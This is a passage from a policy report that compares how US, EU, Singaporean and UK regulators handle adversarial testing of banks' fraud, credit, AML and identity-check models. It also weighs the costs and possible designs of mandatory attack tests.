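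The November 2025 draft suggests what those controls involve. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) says they included testing, cybersecurity and the management of AI from outside suppliers. Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025) adds that the draft's listed risks included data poisoning and prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in the text an AI system reads so that it does what the attacker wants. Both examples concerned generative AI, however, and a lender could easily read them without thinking of false incomes in an ordinary credit model.

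Financial institutions remain responsible for AI that a supplier develops or runs, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports. This should help a bank get permission to attack a vendor's model, because it can tell the vendor that the bank is accountable for the model's failures.

MAS guidelines are not law, and breaking them is not an offence, but MAS can consider poor compliance when it assesses an institution's risk. This gives them more force than SR 26-2, since the American agencies have given up criticising institutions for non-compliance. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for agents.

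Singapore's 2021 guidelines on technology risk use the term "adversarial attack simulation" for staged cyberattacks on an institution's people, processes and technology, similar to DORA's threat-led tests. A bank can carry out the simulations the guidelines expect without testing whether a disguised fraudulent payment would get past its fraud-detection model.

### Britain's model rules and proposed stress tests

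In the United Kingdom, the main text is SS1/23, a supervisory statement by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) that took effect in May 2024. It applies to British banks, building societies and large investment firms with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, which excludes many smaller banks. The statement covers all types of models, and the PRA also asks firms to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that have a material effect on decisions. These methods could include some of the AML rules that SR 26-2 excludes.

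SS1/23 doesn't mention adversarial testing. It calls for an independent review before use, apart from temporary exceptions, and periodic revalidation afterwards, more often for the most important models. Poor performance and significant changes can also lead to a new review. A bank can use these reviews to repeat an attack test, but only if its own validation policy includes one.

The FCA, which supervises the conduct of financial firms, has said it does not plan extra rules for AI and will rely on existing ones. It runs a voluntary programme, AI Live Testing, for firms that are ready to use AI in real markets. For sanctions screening, it has gone further than most regulators by testing firms' systems itself with altered names, which gives firms that expect such a test a good reason to run their own first.

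In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called the authorities' approach to AI too passive and recommended that the Bank of England and the FCA run AI-specific stress tests. The committee was mainly concerned with how firms would cope with a market shock caused by AI. Such a test might simulate many trading systems selling at once, or the failure of a supplier used by most banks. It would not measure how many disguised frauds a particular bank's model misses, although it could plausibly include an attack on a fraud model that several banks share.

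Britain has its own threat-led penetration tests, called CBEST, which a regulator can ask important financial firms to undergo. Like the European version, they are limited because they usually target the bank's IT systems.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Models it covers | Attacks on models | Test before use? | What leads to a re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: SR 26-2 | All four if statistical, mainly at large banks | Not mentioned | Usually, but not enforceable | The bank's judgement; no fixed interval |
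| US: OCC examiner framework | Mainly generative and agentic AI | No test required | Assessment suggested | Material change, as a suggestion |
| New York: Part 504 | AML monitoring and sanctions filtering, including fixed rules | Not mentioned | Yes | Testing after implementation and continuing analysis; yearly certification |
| EU: AI Act, from December 2027 | Credit scoring of individuals | Resistance to poisoning and evasion required, with no prescribed attack test | Yes | Substantial modification; evidence from monitoring |
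| EU: DORA | IT systems behind critical functions, possibly including any of the four | Attacks on live IT systems, for selected firms | Ordinary IT tests only | Yearly IT tests; threat-led tests about every three years |
| EU: authentication exemption | Fraud models that firms use to justify it | Not mentioned | No attack test | Yearly audit; two quarters above the fraud limit end the exemption |
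| EU: EBA onboarding guidelines | Remote identity checks | Tests for impersonation fraud | Yes | Faults, new risks or more fraud attempts |
| Singapore: MAS guidelines, from October 2027 | All four if they use AI, and agents | Poisoning and prompt injection among the draft's listed risks | Life-cycle controls, including testing in the draft, from October 2028 | Life-cycle controls, from October 2028 |
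| UK: SS1/23 | All four, at banks with approved capital models | Not mentioned | Yes, with temporary exceptions | Periodic revalidation, poor performance or significant change |

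## Whether testing should be mandatory, and in what form

The argument for making banks attack their own models is that attackers adapt, ordinary validation misses the weaknesses they exploit, and part of the loss falls on customers and other banks, so banks test too little. There is good evidence that attackers adapt, but very little on how much banks test.

### The case for a requirement

Fraudsters adapt when it is profitable. In Europe, they moved towards payments that are exempt from a second proof of identity. AI could speed up this adaptation. In May 2026 the OCC warned that AI can facilitate fraud and lower the barrier to entry for attackers, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), though this is a supervisor's judgement rather than a measurement. Adaptation also isn't automatic, as online debit fraud in the United States didn't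 jump when chip cards arrived. Launderers probably adapt more slowly than card thieves because they learn less from each attempt.

Ordinary validation misses more weaknesses in some models than in others. In *FraudBench*, realistic attacks badly weakened the loan model but barely affected the online payments model. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the inputs that predict the outcome overlap with those an attacker can change. A bank's usual accuracy figures don't show this overlap, so it has good reason to attack every important model at least once. The case for repeating an expensive test is weaker if an attacker can change almost nothing the model relies on. Retraining can change what the model relies on, but the bank can check this cheaply by measuring how much each new version depends on inputs an attacker can change.

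A bank has less incentive to test when other people bear the losses. European customers bear about 85% of fraud losses on credit transfers. Suppose a test costs $200,000 a year and prevents $1 million of such fraud. A bank that bears 15% of the losses saves $150,000, which is $50,000 less than the test costs, while its customers save $850,000. An account opened by an impostor can also harm people who bank elsewhere. Lenders already have a strong reason to test their credit models, because they lose their own money when a borrower never repays.

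A regulator could instead make firms bear more of the losses from financial crime. Britain makes payment firms refund many scam victims, which gives the firms a reason to test their models even if no rule requires it. This would work less well for money laundering, because victims of the original crime can rarely trace their loss to one bank's monitoring.

The claim that firms test too little is the hardest to establish, because banks rarely publish their attack tests. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (Uddin, 2026) proposes a validation process for fraud models. The process compares models statistically, removes inputs to see which ones matter, tests on later data and on a second data set, and checks the model's explanations. None of these steps simulates an attacker, yet a model can earn the rating "exam-ready". This suggests that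 someone can read the American rules carefully and see no need for an attack test, but it doesn't show what banks do.

Regulators could find out with little effort how many firms have tested their fraud and credit models by attacking them. The Bank of England and the FCA survey financial firms' use of AI every two years, and the fourth edition is due in 2026 (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). They could add the question to that survey, and American agencies could include it in the request for information they promised in April.

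### Who wants firmer rules

The public debate is mostly about AI supervision in general, with little about attack tests on fraud or credit models. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite course from the federal agencies, which left agentic AI out of their guidance. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. That change would help examiners object to a missing attack test before the bank loses any money.

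The agencies, quoted by the law firm Davis Polk, defend their lighter approach as a way "to reduce unnecessary burden". The firm adds that many people found the 2011 guidance too prescriptive yet unclear in key areas. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need. Examiners could ask for adversarial test results when they review a validation, but under the current guidance a bank can decline to run such tests without facing criticism for that alone.

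Industry views vary. *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models* reports that dealers once feared a request for information would lead to rules that stifle innovation, whereas a statement in ABA Banking Journal welcomed the request planned this year. The opinion article in American Banker on the April guidance supports dropping a framework that didn't fit generative AI, but warns that failing to replace it is risky. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, adds that banks must still confront the risks of generative AI without definitive guidance.

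In Britain, the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) called for AI-specific stress tests. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026), the committee noted that neither the Bank of England nor the FCA runs such tests, on cyberattacks or on markets. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, rejected the committee's charge of a "wait and see" approach. She agreed that stress tests are valuable and said the Bank was working to add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, but defended flexible rules because the technology changes quickly. Asked about AI-specific stress tests, the Treasury minister Lord Livermore called stress testing a key tool of the Bank's, according to Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services* (2026). Both sides therefore favour some testing but disagree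 about how much of it should be specific to AI.

Breeden's point about speed is a good reason not to write a list of attacks into law, because the list would soon be out of date. It is a weaker objection to a general duty to test against current attacks. Such a duty would rarely need rewriting but would give banks more room to choose easy attacks.

### What could go wrong with a requirement

A pass could give false assurance. The number of feasible attacks on the *FraudBench* loan model ranged from almost none to thousands, depending on the test protocol. A lender required to report only "the number of successful attacks" could choose the lowest figure without lying. This is a strong argument against certificates that record only a pass, but the regulator can address the problem by requiring lenders to report the threat model, the budget, the false-alarm rate and the failures alongside the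 result.

Publishing the tests could teach attackers how to defeat the models. Keeping general methods secret would achieve little now, because Zeng and colleagues have already released their code for defensive use. A list of the attacks that defeated a particular bank's model last month would be much more useful to a fraudster, so a regulator could publish the categories of attack and the reporting format but keep the test cases and results confidential.

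Secret cases also make it harder for firms to tune their models to the test. The cases become less secret as developers see more results, so the tester has to replace some each time. An anonymous summary of the failures can still help other banks without giving them the cases to train on.

Cost is a serious objection to mandatory testing for small banks. According to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*, the OCC doesn't require community banks to validate their models every year, and its examiners won't criticise a bank solely for how often it validates them if that frequency suits its risks. A compulsory yearly attack test would therefore demand more of these banks than the OCC does for ordinary validation. But if they were completely exempt, fraudsters would know which banks to target.

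Many small banks buy their models, so they could share the cost of testing. If 200 banks use one vendor's fraud model, a $150,000 test would cost each bank $750. Each bank would still need to check its own thresholds and data feeds, which is a much smaller job. A small bank that builds its own model would have to pay for the full test, but it could reasonably test less often if it makes few risky decisions.

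The most persuasive objection is that layered controls matter more than any one model. Suppose a credit model approves 30% of applications with false payslips, and an income check then stops 80% of those approvals, so that 6% of the false applications get through. A rule that covered only the model could push the lender into expensive retraining even though the income check already stops most of the false applications the model approves.

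The objection assumes that the second control works on the applications that fooled the first. If a good forgery fools both, the share that gets through could be as high as 30%. A lender should therefore get credit for a control only after testing it on such forgeries. A sensible requirement would cover the whole decision and count an application as a failure only if the lender would have paid out the loan. The lender should also report the model's own result, because someone may later remove the income check to save money.

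### When a delay is worth it

A test that blocks release also keeps the old model in use. The following figures are invented. A new fraud model would stop $50,000 of theft a day that the old one misses, and an attack test delays it by 14 days, at a cost of $700,000. If the test has a chance p of averting a $10 million loss, it pays when

p × $10,000,000 > $700,000

or when p is above 7%.

Here p is the chance that the model has a weakness attackers would exploit, that the test finds it, and that the bank then fixes it, so p is smaller than the chance that the model has a weakness. With a 20% chance of a weakness that attackers would exploit, a 60% chance of finding it and a 70% chance of fixing it, p is 8.4%, and the test is barely worth its cost. If the testers' work costs another $150,000, the break-even p rises to 8.5%, and the test is no longer worth it.

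A bank making this decision for itself could need a much higher chance. Suppose it bears 15% of all fraud losses, including those during the delay, but pays the testers in full:

(0.15 × $700,000 + $150,000) / (0.15 × $10,000,000) = 17%

If p is between 8.5% and 17%, the test is worth its cost to the bank and its customers together, but not to the bank alone. A requirement would do the most good in this range. Below 8.5%, total costs would exceed total benefits, although customers would still gain if p were above 7%, because the bank pays the testers.

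The calculation changes in an emergency. Suppose fraudsters have found a way past the current model, and the update would stop $400,000 of theft a day. The table leaves out the testers' fees and still uses the $10 million loss.

| Situation | Cost of the delay | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Routine update, 14-day delay | $700,000 | 7% |
| Routine update, with 11 of the 14 days running alongside other checks | $150,000 | 1.5% |
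| Emergency update, 14-day delay | $5,600,000 | 56% |
| Emergency update, with a temporary rule that stops 75% of the theft | $1,400,000 | 14% |
| Emergency update, 2-day test | $800,000 | 8% |

A fixed 14-day gate would be a bad policy during an attack because few tests have a 56% chance of averting a disaster. The two-day test is less attractive than it looks, since it would probably find fewer weaknesses and so have a lower chance of averting a disaster too. A temporary rule allows time for a proper test if fraudsters don't quickly work around it.

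All of these break-evens compare testing with never testing, but the bank could also release the model at once and test it over the next 14 days. Compared with that option, testing before release averts only the losses from those two weeks. If the $10 million would build up evenly over a year, those losses would be about $384,000, less than the $700,000 cost of the delay. In that case, releasing first would be better even for the routine update, and even if the weakness were certain. If attackers could take nearly all of the $10 million in the first two weeks, the break-even would go back to about 7%. The choice between testing before and after release therefore depends heavily on how fast the losses would arrive and whether the bank could reverse them.

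### Five designs for four kinds of model

A regulator could set a fixed pass mark, or require banks to test their models and explain the results. It could also set stricter duties where the possible harm is greater, run the tests itself or through an industry group, or let banks release models quickly and test them afterwards. A regulator can combine these designs, and each suits some models better than others.

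| Design | Credit | Payment fraud | AML | KYC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard pass mark | Poor: a lender can pass by refusing more honest applicants | Poor: new attacks soon make the mark outdated | Poor: covers only schemes the tester invented | Good: laboratories already measure error rates |
| Duty to test and explain | Good: can include the effect on honest applicants | Good, if banks repeat the test after changes | Good: the bank can explain what it cannot see | Good: covers the bank's own app and retry limits |
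| Tiers by harm and exposure | Fast online loans first | Instant payments first | Banks with many high-risk accounts first | Remote account opening first |
| Supervisor-run or shared tests | Limited: lenders' forms and cut-offs differ | Useful for vendors' models | Very useful: schemes cross several banks | Useful for vendors' products |
| Release first, test after | Rarely justified | Justified during an attack | Sometimes, if the old system keeps running | Rarely: the bank can pause remote opening |

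Pass marks work best for know-your-customer (KYC) products because outside laboratories already test them with attacks, and a bank can adopt limits such as NIST's 7%. But the pass mark should apply to each kind of fake separately, and the regulator has to update the fakes used in the tests as deepfakes improve.

A duty to test and explain suits all four models reasonably well, but the reports have to differ. A lender should report how a new defence affects honest applicants, while a card issuer should report how many cards an attacker would lose before succeeding. An AML team should report which schemes would leave too little trace in its own records to be detected. But a bank can explain away almost any test result, so the regulator needs the power to demand a fix or restrict the model's use.

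Tiered testing requirements can keep costs down. According to Morrison Foerster, the factors a bank may consider under the OCC's framework for agents include the consequences of a decision, its effect on customers and whether the bank can reverse it. Reversibility is especially useful for deciding which models need a test before release. A bank can unblock a card in minutes, but it can't easily recover an instant payment or a loan to someone who has disappeared. An institution's size alone is a poor guide, because a small online lender that pays out within minutes could be more exposed than a large bank that meets its borrowers.

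Shared tests would be most useful in AML. A supervisor could simulate a laundering scheme across several banks, give each bank only the payments it would normally see, and then combine the alerts. If a scheme crosses four banks and each independently has a 25% chance of raising an alert, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. No bank could measure this combined rate on its own, and the supervisor would also learn whether one bank's alert leads anyone to the accounts at the other three.

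British firms already share some test material. An industry and government taskforce has published two severe cyber scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies, according to Breeden. A similar library of disguised payments and laundering schemes would help banks that can't afford their own researchers. But if every bank relied on the same library, they could all miss the same attack, so banks would still need some tests of their own.

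Releasing first and testing afterwards suits payment fraud models, but the exception needs limits. The bank should still run its automated attacks, which can take only hours, before release and keep the old model ready in case the new one fails. Permission to use the new model could lapse after 14 days unless the bank has finished the full test. The regulator should count how often each bank uses the exception. If a bank releases 12 versions in a year and calls nine of them emergencies, it is probably using the exception to avoid testing.
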